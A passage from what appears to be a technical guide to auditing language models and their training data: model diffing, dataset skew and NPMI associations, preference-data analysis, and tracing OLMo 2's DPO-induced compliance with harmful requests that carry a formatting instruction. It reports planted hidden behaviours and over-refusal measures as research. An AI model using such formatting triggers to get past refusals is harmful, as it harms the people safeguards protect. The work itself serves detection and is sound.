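*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, between an adapted version of Jiang and colleagues' method and an improved language-model baseline. The baseline extracts differences from each pair of responses, embeds and clusters them, and summarises each cluster. Both methods generated hypotheses from 1,000 chat prompts, and a judge tested the hypotheses on 500 other prompts. The methods were about equally accurate, and their findings were about equally interesting. Neel Nanda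 co-authored this paper and the ones by Jiang and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues, so the disagreement isn't between rival groups.

The methods differed mainly in how abstract their findings were. When a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, the baseline reported "tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. In another test, the researchers compared a small Qwen model with a version trained on risky financial advice. The baseline reported that the retrained model gave harmful advice, while the SAE method described its responses as overly simple or confident. Only the baseline detected that the average response length had fallen from 496 tokens to 68.

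Kempf and colleagues also criticise the frequency difference, which Jiang and colleagues used to argue that the SAE found bigger differences. They replace it with two numbers. Frequency f is the share of response pairs in which the judge sees the behaviour more strongly in one response, and accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the hypothesis names the right model. The frequency difference combines them:

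difference = f × (2 × accuracy − 1)

The finding about harmful advice had an accuracy of 100 per cent and a frequency of 3.4 per cent, so its frequency difference is 3.4 points. A trivial habit would get the same difference if the judge detected it in every pair but attributed it to the right model only 51.7 per cent of the time. The harmful advice matters far more to an auditor, so the size of a frequency difference is a poor guide to what to investigate first.

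On this evidence, a language-model baseline is the better starting point for comparing two models, because its findings are easier to interpret and it needs no access to activations. An SAE is more useful for comparing many corpora repeatedly or looking for quirks of wording and format that a summary would omit. It is also reasonable for grouping texts by style, if the analyst checks that it has enough suitable latents.

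Neither method found the planted behaviour in Kempf and colleagues' hardest test, where a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was female. Both instead detected side effects of the training, such as shorter, less detailed responses. Only a few of the chat prompts could have revealed the assumption, and even on those the model rarely showed it.

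## Finding skewed content and accidental associations in datasets

A dataset can contain too much or too little of something, or two things that occur together when they shouldn't. Either fault can exist without the other. For example, women and engineers could each make up half of a set of invented biographies, so that neither group is underrepresented, yet every engineer could be a man. An auditor finds the first fault by comparing a group's share with a reference, and the second by comparing how often two features occur together with how often they would by chance.

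### Choosing a reference

Suppose 6 per cent of the examples in an SFT corpus are about medicine. That figure alone doesn't show whether the corpus is skewed. The auditor also needs reference shares, and can then calculate a ratio for each cluster c:

r_c = p_c / q_c

Here p_c is the cluster's share of the corpus and q_c is its share of the reference. If medical texts make up 6 per cent of the corpus and 3 per cent of users' questions, the ratio is 2 and medicine is over-represented. If they made up 12 per cent of the pool from which the developers chose their examples, the ratio is 0.5, so the selection removed medical texts more often than others. Both results are correct because they use different references. Usage logs are a good reference for checking whether the training data suits the model's work, the unfiltered pool for checking what a filter did, and census figures for checking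 whether a group of people is missing.

The auditor should sort both collections into the same clusters, either by clustering them together or by assigning the reference texts to the clusters of the first corpus. If the auditor clusters them separately, the two clusters titled "medicine" may have different boundaries, and the ratio will partly measure that difference.

A topic's share of a dataset also depends on whether it is measured in documents or tokens. If a topic accounts for 10 per cent of documents but its documents are five times as long as the rest, it accounts for 36 per cent of the tokens (50/140). Tokens are usually the better unit for pretraining data, because the model learns from every token.

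Small differences in a cluster's share between two collections may be noise. The standard error of a share p in a random sample of n texts is √(p(1 − p)/n). If a cluster contains 6 per cent of 10,000 examples and 3 per cent of 1,000 user questions, the standard errors are 0.24 and 0.54 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is 0.59 points, so a gap of 3 points is very unlikely to be chance. With hundreds of clusters, though, several will differ by two standard errors or more even if the two collections have the same composition.

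### Pretraining data

Some audits of pretraining data count problems specified in advance rather than search for unknown ones. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) applied sixteen analyses to ten corpora, including the Pile, C4 and RedPajama. About half of the documents in RedPajama and in LAION-2B-en were duplicates. The audit also found toxic language, personal information and text from test sets used to evaluate models. Treating duplicates as a problem implies a comparison with a corpus that has one copy of each document, so that a page's influence doesn't depend on how many sites copied it.

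The share of a dataset that each topic takes up is harder to judge. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) studied 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, in *Organize the Web*. They wrote two lists of 24 categories each, one for topic (such as health) and one for format (such as tutorial or comment section), and revised them after checking how a large language model applied them to sample pages. Labelling the whole corpus with that model would have cost too much, so they trained small classifiers to imitate it.

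They also ran k-means with 24 clusters and compared the result with their categories using normalised mutual information, which is 0 when two groupings are unrelated and 1 when they match exactly. The clusters scored 0.46 against topic but only 0.13 against format, and 576 clusters gave almost the same scores. An auditor who looked only at cluster shares could therefore notice that a filter had removed a topic but miss that it had removed most comment sections.

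Wettig and colleagues compared the corpus before and after applying two popular quality filters. FineWeb-Edu scores pages by educational value, and DCLM-fasttext selects text that resembles a reference collection consisting mostly of GPT-4 conversations. Both filters increased the shares of politics, health, science and technology, and history. FineWeb-Edu changed the mix of topics more, while DCLM-fasttext kept far more pages about entertainment and games, as well as more comment sections and creative writing.

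To measure how much these shifts matter, the researchers copied each filter's mixture of topics and formats but chose pages at random within each category, then trained one-billion-parameter models on the resulting datasets. The table gives percentage accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, and the average across nine tests, including MMLU.

| Training data | MMLU | Average of nine tests |
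|---|---|---|
| Corpus before quality filtering | 30.3 | 51.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 34.3 | 54.2 |
| Random pages in FineWeb-Edu's mixture | 33.2 | 53.8 |
| DCLM-fasttext | 33.4 | 55.1 |
| Random pages in DCLM-fasttext's mixture | 32.0 | 52.8 |

The mixture alone reproduced 84 per cent of FineWeb-Edu's average gain, so most of the "quality" this filter adds comes from selecting certain kinds of page. The mixture reproduced only 35 per cent of DCLM-fasttext's gain, so that filter must mostly be selecting better pages within each category, which comparing the categories' shares can't detect.

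Favouring some kinds of content when filtering can also make a model worse at some tasks. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, the model trained on text selected by the FineWeb-Edu filter scored 56.0 per cent, 1.5 points below the model trained on the unfiltered corpus. When Wettig and colleagues kept the filter but set the mixture of topics and formats themselves, the score rose to 62.5 per cent.

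The researchers had chosen that mixture to suit both MMLU and HellaSwag, which call for quite different data. Their method favoured science, history and health for MMLU, and hobbies, fashion and tutorials for HellaSwag. A corpus that is short of fashion pages is thus skewed for HellaSwag but not for MMLU. The researchers caution that these mixtures rest on fairly few small training runs and may not suit larger models. Their categories also leave out some faults, such as factual errors.

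### Evaluation sets

In an evaluation set, a skewed share directly distorts the score. If cluster c contains a share w_c of the questions and the model answers a share a_c of them correctly, the overall score is

S = Σ_c w_c a_c

Suppose 60 per cent of the questions are school arithmetic, where the model scores 95 per cent, and the other 40 per cent are about law, where it scores 50 per cent. The overall score is 77 per cent. If only 20 per cent of users' questions are arithmetic and the rest are about law, the weighted score for those users is 59 per cent. An auditor can reweight the scores this way without writing new questions, but only if each cluster is large enough. With ten legal questions, a score of 50 per cent has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

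Reweighting a dataset cannot help with a group that is missing from it. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews datasets for testing whether language models treat groups unfairly. It narrows 137 candidates to 16 and finds that most cover only English. A good score on an English-only test is weak evidence that a model is fair in languages such as Spanish, where grammatical gender creates different problems.

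Evaluation sets can contain accidental associations too. Many fairness tests use pairs of sentences that should differ only in the group they mention. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a Black woman and a White man each say that they love a song. If a model rates the two sentences differently, this pair can't show whether race or gender was responsible, because both change.

Training data can also be contaminated with test questions. A model may then memorize the answers and get inflated scores, even if the data has the right mix of topics. *What's In My Big Data?* found contamination from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of what pronouns refer to, and from parts of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older collections of language tests.

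### Measuring association

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 prompt-response pairs. Feature A, such as a numbered list in the prompt, occurs in 400 pairs. Feature B, such as an expression of hope in the response, occurs in 200.

| | B present | B absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A present | 150 | 250 | 400 |
| A absent | 50 | 9,550 | 9,600 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

If the features were independent, about 400 × 200 / 10,000 = 8 pairs would have both. The actual number is 150, almost 19 times as many. Jiang and colleagues express such an excess as normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

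NPMI(A, B) = log[p(A, B) / (p(A) p(B))] / −log p(A, B)

Here p(A, B) is the share of texts with both features. In this example, the numerator is ln(0.015 / (0.04 × 0.02)) = ln 18.75 = 2.93 and the denominator is −ln 0.015 = 4.20, so the NPMI is about 0.70. The NPMI is 1 if the features only occur together, 0 if they are independent, and close to −1 if they almost never occur together.

NPMI divides by −log p(A, B) because rare features would otherwise get the highest values. Without this division, two features that always occur together would score 6.9 if they were in 10 of the 10,000 pairs, but only 2.3 if they were in 1,000. The division gives both cases an NPMI of 1. Two features that each occur only once, in the same text, also get a 1, so the auditor should set a minimum number of occurrences.

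The researchers also considered a simpler measure, the larger of p(A | B) and p(B | A). In the example these are 150/200 = 75 per cent and 150/400 = 37.5 per cent, so the measure is 75 per cent. It is easier to interpret but doesn't account for how common each feature is. A feature that occurs in 80 per cent of all texts will also occur in about 80 per cent of the texts with any unrelated feature, so the measure will be high.

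### Discarding obvious pairs

The 61,521 labelled latents in Jiang and colleagues' SAE make about 1.9 billion possible pairs. Most strong associations are trivial, because a text that mentions a dog usually also activates a latent for pets. The researchers therefore embed the latents' descriptions and keep only pairs with a high NPMI and dissimilar descriptions. In their tests on real data, they required an NPMI above 0.6 and a similarity below 0.2.

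The researchers also drop latents that a language model judges to be about syntax, since these are rarely of interest. They can discard a pair if both latents are mostly active on the same word or on neighbouring words, because the two probably represent the same thing under different descriptions.

These filters can hide a real fault. For example, a latent for insults and one for hostility towards immigrants might have descriptions similar enough for the pair to be filtered out, even though an audit should report that association. A wrong description can also make a trivial pair look surprising, so someone still has to read the texts in which both latents are active.

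### The planted-correlation test

To test the method, Jiang and colleagues planted associations in a corpus. They took 990 texts from the Pile and added ten that a language model had written to contain one unusual combination. There were three versions: Croatian text full of emojis, discussions of baseball rules in slang, and conservative opinions on economics in an academic tone. The third contains two associations, linking economics to both tone and political slant.

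The SAE method recovered all of these associations. As a baseline, the researchers gave a language model the 1,000 texts and asked it for up to ten associations between meaningfully different features. Whether it found the planted associations depended on the order of the texts, even with the model's randomness turned off.

A larger test used 10,000 texts and varied the share of planted ones. The SAE method still found relevant pairs when only 0.1 per cent of the texts were planted. The language model couldn't process the whole corpus at once, so it received ten batches of 1,000. The table shows the number of batches in which it found each association.

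| Planted association | 0.2% planted | 0.5% planted | 1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and political slant | 1 | 3 | 6 |

When planted texts made up 1 per cent of the data, the model found each association in at least one batch, so running such a baseline several times and pooling its answers is much better than running it once. At 0.2 per cent, or about two planted texts per batch, it found almost nothing.

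The comparison favours the SAE method in one respect. The language model could name only ten associations per batch, whereas the SAE method returned a long list of candidates, and the researchers counted a pair as relevant if its descriptions contained certain keywords. For the Croatian texts, a pair with a latent described as "Russian" would have counted, but an auditor who didn't know the answer might easily have overlooked it.

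The NPMI threshold can also exclude a rare association. Suppose a corpus of 10,000 texts includes 1,000 with emojis and ten in Croatian, and all ten Croatian texts contain emojis. If the two features were unrelated, we would expect only one Croatian text with emojis, so ten out of ten is very unlikely to be chance. But the NPMI is only ln 10 / ln 1,000 = 0.33, well below the threshold of 0.8 that Jiang and colleagues used in the larger test. An auditor looking for rare faults should use a lower threshold for rare features and compare observed counts with expected ones.

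### Internet comments and the Pile

To check associations in real corpora, Jiang and colleagues relabelled the two latents in each pair, had an LLM judge look for each property separately in a sample of the texts, and recalculated the NPMI from the judge's answers. They did this for 5,000 internet comments from CivilComments and 5,000 texts from the Pile. The SAE's pairs generally had higher recalculated NPMIs than the associations proposed by a language model or by a topic model that allows correlated topics.

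In the Pile, latents for questions and answers occurred together with latents for software, and latents for biography occurred with latents for categories. The first pattern came from Stack Exchange-style discussions, and the second from Wikipedia articles that list their categories at the end. Both sites are major sources for the Pile, so neither association is a fault in itself, but they show that the method can reveal where a corpus came from.

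The researchers report that the language model failed to find similar associations, but that seems too harsh a judgment of its results on the Pile. The proposals they list repeatedly pair programming with a question-and-answer format, and one of these pairs had an NPMI of 0.84 based on the judge's answers. The model's more common weakness was proposing associations that were true but too obvious to be useful, such as one between medical studies and medical terminology, which had an NPMI of 0.94. It also proposed a link in CivilComments between criticism of "fake news" and discussion of Russian election interference, but the judge found no comment with both.

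The main finding on CivilComments was the association, mentioned in the first section, between latents for offensive language and latents for race, gender and religion. Labelling faults, in which harmless comments are marked as offensive because they name a group, can't have produced this pattern, because the activations depend on the words of the comments and not on their toxicity labels. A latent described as "offensive language" might itself respond to the names of groups, though the judge mostly confirmed the associations.

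The simpler explanation is that people abuse others for their race, gender or religion. If harmless comments were labelled as abusive, the auditor should correct the labels. If the comments really are abusive, changing their labels would teach a model to accept abuse. Even with accurate labels, a classifier could still learn to treat a group's name as a sign of offence. The remedy is to add inoffensive comments that mention the group.

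Such an association is also easy to misstate. Suppose 500 of 5,000 comments mention religion, and 150 of those are offensive, as are 450 of the other 4,500. Comments about religion are three times as likely to be offensive as the others (30 per cent against 10), but most are inoffensive, and three quarters of the offensive comments don't mention religion. The NPMI would be only 0.26, so a search with a threshold of 0.6 would miss the association.

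### The stock phrase in Tulu-3's training data

Associations between prompts and responses deserve particular attention because SFT can teach them to the model. Jiang and colleagues found one in 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B into Tulu-3. Latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a notation for formulas) in the prompt occurred together with latents for hope in the response. When the researchers read the examples, they found the phrase "I hope it is correct", the first section's example, in answers to mathematics problems.

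The language-model baseline missed this. Its proposals included strong associations that the training was meant to produce, such as answering translation requests with translations and requests for JSON, a data format, with JSON.

The researchers next looked for the part of the prompt that was associated with the phrase. By comparing subsets of the examples, they identified five candidate features, including mathematical content, LaTeX, multi-part questions and a character in the problem. They confirmed that mathematics prompts with the phrase in their answers tended to have these features, then wrote new prompts that varied the features and tested Tulu-3 on those prompts.

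Tulu-3 had learned to produce the phrase, mainly in response to questions with several parts and a character. It did so even for some intermediate-difficulty programming questions with both features, and less often when the question had one part and no character. The habit therefore depended partly on the form of the question rather than its subject. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a different fine-tuned version of the same base model, never used the phrase. The fine-tuning data is therefore a very likely source, though only retraining without the examples would prove it.

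The developers had used a language model to write these answers, and their formatting instructions required the phrase. Jiang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the developers wanted Tulu-3 to learn it.

The habit is harmless, and a simple count of the most repeated sentences in the responses would probably have exposed it, but would not have linked it to the form of the prompt. That link led to the test on programming questions. An auditor who knew only that the phrase occurred in mathematics answers would have had no reason to look there.

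### What preference data can and does reward

Preference data includes a rater's choice between two responses to a prompt. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the ways the two responses differ, from its expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict the rater's choice. If both responses are always polite, raters can't express a preference about politeness, even if they care about it.

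The method adapts HypotheSAEs, described in the previous section, to pairs of responses. The researchers embed both responses, subtract one embedding from the other and train a small SAE on the differences. It has only 32 latents, of which about four are active for each pair. A language model describes each latent, and the researchers keep the description only if it predicts the latent's activation on other pairs. They then estimate each latent's effect on the choice with a logistic regression:

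Pr(the rater prefers A) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, z is the latent's activation and ℓ is the difference in length between the responses. The regression includes ℓ to control for length, for the reason given in the previous section. It still doesn't show that a feature caused the choice.

Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. The table gives some of their results. The effect is the change in the response's predicted chance of winning, in percentage points.

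| Dataset | Feature of the response | Effect | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
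| Reddit | Gives a joke instead of advice | +3 | 11% |

LMArena is a public website where users vote between two models' answers. HH-RLHF contains paid crowdworkers' choices, PRISM focuses on contentious subjects, and Community Alignment has raters in five countries.

The result on sustainability shows why an auditor should read the examples. The prompts suggested that sustainability had little to do with the questions. Dislike of environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since 75 per cent of the raters described themselves as politically left or centre. A model trained on this data could still learn to avoid the subject when it is relevant.

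The preferences that could be measured in each dataset depended heavily on how its developers had produced the responses. PRISM's responses came from 21 different models and differed mostly in tone, style and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses differed more in content. A single model wrote four for each prompt, with instructions to express diverse values. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which presents a toolkit for measuring such traits, found a similar contrast in formatting. Bold and italic text had a relevance of 0.60 in arena data but only 0.02 in PRISM, so a model trained on PRISM can learn almost nothing from it about whether people like bold text.

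Preferences also differ between the datasets. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred in Reddit and LMArena data but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often combine several preference datasets, and opposite preferences may then cancel out or affect the model in unintended ways.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found no general preference for agreement among raters in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) or Community Alignment. Such a preference is a common explanation for sycophancy, in which models tell users what they want to hear. The responses being compared were most often equally agreeable, and in Community Alignment the chosen and rejected responses barely differed in agreeableness overall. Raters did prefer agreement for particular combinations of claims, users and rater instructions, which an auditor could miss by checking only the average.

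Instead of using an SAE, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) has a language model propose written principles that explain the choices. Movva and colleagues report that their SAE method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, including harmful ones on LMArena that *Inverse Constitutional AI* missed. The reasons that raters wrote for their choices independently support the SAE method, since 60 per cent of them matched at least one of the pair's active latents, compared with 33 per cent for randomly chosen inactive ones.

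### Votes against refusals on LMArena

Refusing a request had the largest effect of any feature on LMArena. That effect is an average over refusals in general. In the pairs that activated the refusal latent most strongly, one response correctly refused a toxic request while the other often complied, and users overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response. The latent may be broader than its description, since it was active in 16 per cent of pairs while an LLM judge found explicit refusals in only 8.8 per cent. However, *Feedback Forensics* reports a similar result, with votes in its arena data showing little or no preference for less harmful responses.

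Movva and colleagues then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the pairs that activated the latent most strongly. They trained one reward model, which predicts the response people will prefer, on the original votes and another on the altered votes. Accuracy on the safety questions of a standard test rose from 8.9 per cent with the original votes to 46.2 per cent with the altered ones, and guessing would give 25 per cent. Results on the other parts of the test, such as mathematics, barely changed. The second model still chose the wrong response more than half the time, but the experiment is good evidence that those pairs had taught the first model to prefer unsafe answers.

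LMArena's votes are also evaluation data, because the site uses them to rank models. When the researchers recalculated the ranking with the swapped votes, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. The new ranking replaces some users' votes with the researchers' judgement of what is safe, so anyone who makes such a correction should publish both rankings.

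## Tracing a model's behaviour to groups of training examples

A suspicious cluster in the training data doesn't show that the model learned anything from it. Suppose an auditor finds 500 preference pairs in which the accepted response complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses. The same data may also contain 2,000 pairs that reward refusal. The model may have complied with such requests before training on these pairs, or a later stage of training may have reversed the effect. Movva and colleagues could attribute a reward model's preference for unsafe answers to the LMArena votes only because they swapped the votes and retrained the model.

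A model can also acquire a habit when its training data has no obvious cluster of examples showing that habit. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) searched 260,000 preference pairs used to train the open language model OLMo 3 for requests for advice in 26 product categories. The brand that the model picks appeared only three times in the accepted answers and once in the rejected ones, yet training on the pairs changed the model's brand preferences.

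### Behaviour-change and datapoint vectors

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri compare the change in a model's behaviour with the change that each training example rewards. They study OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), at two checkpoints: just after SFT and just after DPO. For a test prompt p, let r₀ be the SFT model's response and r₁ the DPO model's. The behaviour-change vector is

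v_behaviour = ā(p, r₁) − ā(p, r₀)

where ā(p, r) is the model's average activation over the tokens of response r. For a preference pair d with prompt p_d, accepted response r⁺ and rejected response r⁻, the datapoint vector is

v_d = ā(p_d, r⁺) − ā(p_d, r⁻)

The SFT model supplies all the activations, including those for the DPO model's responses, which it reads without having written them. The third formula fills a matrix with the cosine similarity between every test prompt i and every training pair j:

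S(i, j) = cos(v_behaviour(i), v_d(j))

A high value means that the pair rewards the same kind of change that the model shows on that prompt.

Suppose activations have only two numbers, the first for complying with the request and the second for length.

| | SFT or rejected response | DPO or accepted response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1: a harmful request | (0, 1) | (3, 2) | (3, 1) |
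| Prompt 2: a greeting | (3, 1) | (3, 3) | (0, 2) |
| Pair A: compliance accepted, refusal rejected | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Pair B: long answer accepted, short one rejected | (3, 1) | (3, 4) | (0, 3) |

The similarity between prompt 1 and pair A is 9 / (√10 × 3) ≈ 0.95. The full matrix is:

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Prompt 2 | 0 | 1 |

Pair A may therefore have caused the new compliance, and pair B the longer greeting. Swapping the labels of pair A would reverse its vector and change the 0.95 to −0.95.

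### Reordering the matrix

With hundreds of prompts and pairs in random order, the matrix looks like noise. Xiao and Aranguri reorder it using Ward's method, a form of hierarchical clustering. It starts with each row as a separate cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that add least to J, the sum of squared distances that k-means also minimises. Merging clusters A and B adds

ΔJ = |A||B| / (|A| + |B|) × ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

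where |A| is the number of rows in A and μ_A is their average. If a third prompt had the row (0.90, 0.20), merging it with prompt 1 would add about 0.01 and merging it with prompt 2 about 0.7, so it would join prompt 1. The researchers cluster the columns in the same way. Similar prompts and similar pairs end up next to each other, and a heat map of the matrix shows blocks of colour that a person can inspect.

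This clustering ignores what a prompt is about, unlike those in the earlier sections. Two prompts on unrelated subjects have similar rows if the same training pairs push the model in the direction it moved on both prompts.

### The clusters in OLMo 2

The main heat map uses 350 random prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and 350 random training pairs. Xiao and Aranguri kept only rows and columns with at least one similarity above 0.4. They identified three changes in behaviour and measured each separately.

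| Change after DPO | Measure | SFT model | DPO model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold headings | Bold markers per response, 500 random prompts | 1.1 | 6.1 |
| Longer replies to greetings | Tokens per reply, 16 greetings | 20 | 34 |
| Compliance with harmful requests that carry a harmless formatting instruction | Share of harmful responses, 120 prompts | near 0% | 7.6% |

Without the formatting instruction, the DPO model still refused nearly all of these requests, so a safety test that used only plain harmful requests would have missed the problem. The rate with the instruction was 25 per cent in the larger OLMo 2 32B.

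In the pairs most similar to the harmful prompts, a complying response was marked as better than a refusal. Another cluster contained pairs in which the refusal was correctly marked as better, and these had negative similarities with the harmful prompts. Some of the data therefore pushed the model towards complying and some towards refusing, so an auditor who read only one cluster would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

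The eight fresh samples from the first section showed the same clusters, but the researchers reviewed them by eye and already knew which clusters to expect. The samples, of 500 pairs each, cover only about 1 per cent of the training data (4,000 of 378,341 pairs). A fault affecting 100 pairs of the full data would contribute about one pair to all eight samples combined, so this method mainly finds common faults.

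It is less clear that clustering discovered the harmful behaviour. The paper presents the behaviour as found by its unsupervised method, but on the website of Goodfire, where Aranguri works, Xiao and Aranguri explain that they first noticed it because certain LMSYS prompts have a very specific format. The harmful cluster mixed those prompts with ordinary harmful requests, and Xiao and Aranguri do not claim that clustering alone would have rediscovered the behaviour. The heat map showed that DPO had made the model more compliant, but a person had to work out that the formatting instruction was the trigger.

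### Removing or swapping pairs and retraining

To test whether the suspect pairs caused the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri needed to rank all 378,341 pairs. They had a language model write 8,000 harmful prompts and kept the 150 for which only the DPO model gave a response with any toxicity, and only when the prompt included a formatting instruction. They averaged the 150 behaviour-change vectors to get a probe. Adding the probe to the SFT model's activations raised the rate of harmful responses from 0 to 29 per cent on prompts with the instruction but had little effect on prompts without it, so the probe represents this behaviour rather than harmfulness in general.

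They then ranked the pairs by similarity to the probe, either removed the top pairs or swapped their accepted and rejected responses, and repeated the DPO training from the SFT checkpoint. For comparison, they also ranked the pairs with two other methods. LESS estimates a pair's influence from its gradient, the direction in which training on the pair would change the model's weights. An LLM judge scores how much more toxic the accepted response is than the rejected one.

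Each retrained model gave 100 responses to each of 120 LMSYS prompts, and GPT-5-mini judged whether they were harmful. The table gives the percentage of responses judged harmful, which was 7.63% with the original data.

| Ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 swapped | 12,000 swapped | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
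| Gradient (LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| LLM judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, about 8 per cent of the data, cut the rate by 63 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for removing 30,000 random pairs. This is strong evidence that the highest-ranked pairs contributed to the behaviour.

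The judge seems adequate for this purpose. It agreed with a human on 90.6 per cent of 500 responses, and it classified almost none of the SFT model's answers as harmful, so it can't be misclassifying many refusals as harmful.

### How far to trust the differences

The probe's advantage over the other rankings is much less certain than the overall effect. The probe did best in three of the six conditions. The judge did better when the researchers removed 3,000 pairs, and LESS did better in both conditions with 12,000 pairs. With 12,000 pairs swapped, the probe did worse than random selection (6.33 against 5.16). Xiao and Aranguri suggest that a small number of corrected pairs can't outweigh the remaining faulty ones, but LESS reduced the rate to 2.57 with the same number of swaps.

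An auditor with a limited budget might well prefer the judge. Removing the 3,000 pairs it ranked highest, less than 1 per cent of the data, lowered the rate to 3.48. The probe's best result was slightly lower, but it came from removing ten times as many pairs.

Swapping 30,000 random pairs lowered the rate from 7.63 to 4.96, nearly half the reduction from swapping the same number chosen by the probe, which lowered it to 1.66. The random swaps probably had this effect because wrong labels weaken DPO as a whole and leave the model closer to the SFT checkpoint, which refused these requests. The probe's result should therefore be compared with 4.96, which means that choosing the right pairs reduced the rate by about 67 per cent rather than the 78 per cent measured from 7.63.

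The paper gives 95 per cent intervals of about 0.2 to 0.5 points on either side of each rate, calculated by resampling the 120 prompts. These intervals leave out the variation between training runs, because the researchers report only one run per condition. If removing random pairs has no effect of its own, the baseline and the three random removals are four runs of the same experiment and give some idea of this variation. Their results (7.63, 6.78, 8.18 and 6.67) have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so two single runs would typically differ by about a point. The fall from 7.63 to 2.86 is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the probe's leads over the judge with 30,000 removals (2.86 against 3.61) and over LESS with 30,000 swaps (1.66 against 2.51) could easily be.

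The intervals also look too narrow. If all 12,000 responses were independent, the margin for the baseline would be 1.96 × √(0.0763 × 0.9237 / 12,000), or 0.48 percentage points. The reported margin is 0.36 points, although resampling prompts should normally give one wider than 0.48, because some prompts elicit far more compliance than others. One of the researchers' example prompts elicited compliance in 95 per cent of responses.

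The probe may have had another small advantage because the researchers chose which layer's activations to use by testing on the same 120 prompts they later used to compare the rankings. They built the probe itself from separate prompts.

### What the changes cost

Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge, and each retraining run costs extra. The $30 does not include building the probe, for which the researchers generated 100 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, with and without the formatting instruction, from both checkpoints. GPT-5-mini rated all 3.2 million responses. The judge's ranking needed about 757,000 ratings, so at the same price per rating, the ratings for the probe would cost over $2,000. LESS used the same 150 prompts as the probe and shares this cost, but the judge does not. A smaller set of prompts might be enough, but for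 a single behaviour the probe is not clearly the cheapest choice.

The researchers also tested the retrained models on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), IFEval (how well a model follows instructions) and XSTest (here, the share of safe requests that a model wrongly refuses).

| Model | GSM8K (%) | IFEval (%) | Safe requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 53.8 | 65.2 | 14.4 |
| DPO on the original data | 72.5 | 70.9 | 6.8 |
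| DPO, probe's top 30,000 removed | 72.9 | 71.7 | 9.2 |
| DPO, probe's top 30,000 swapped | 68.2 | 73.7 | 11.2 |
| DPO, 30,000 random pairs swapped | 68.5 | 73.5 | 10.8 |

Removal is a safer default than swapping labels. It did no clear harm, since the small rise in wrong refusals is within the margin of error. Swapping lowered the mathematics score by about four points, whether the researchers chose the pairs with the probe or at random. This fits the explanation that swapping labels weakens the training, although the instruction-following score did not fall.

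Whether a pair is faulty also depends on the developer's policy. One of the five top-ranked pairs rewarded a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, which many developers would allow. One pair at the other end of the ranking rewarded refusing to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. The scores form a bell curve around zero, with no gap separating faulty pairs from sound ones, so someone has to choose a cutoff.

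### Tracing pairs to the models that wrote them

Ai2 built the preference data by sampling responses from 20 language models and having GPT-4o grade them. It used the best response as the accepted one and a random other response as the rejected one. Xiao and Aranguri checked whether some of the 20 models were overrepresented among the top-ranked accepted responses. InternLM-2.5-20B had the highest rate in the probe's ranking, with 1.87 per cent of its accepted responses in the top 3,000, about 2.4 times the average.

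They then removed every pair with a response from the four most over-represented models and retrained. The harmful rate fell to 2.33 per cent when the probe identified the four models, and to 1.17 per cent when a variant of the probe did. The variant compares each pair with each of the 150 vectors and takes the highest similarity.

The rate of 1.17 per cent is the lowest in the paper, but the four models wrote about 93,000 of the accepted responses, so excluding them removed at least a quarter of the data. The paper reports no control that excluded four randomly chosen models. The different rankings selected different sets of four, and removing any of these sets reduced the rate to 3.28 per cent or less. These results are hardly enough to show that particular models were responsible, but they suggest checking the source of each response before spending money on ranking individual pairs.

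### What the OLMo 2 case leaves open

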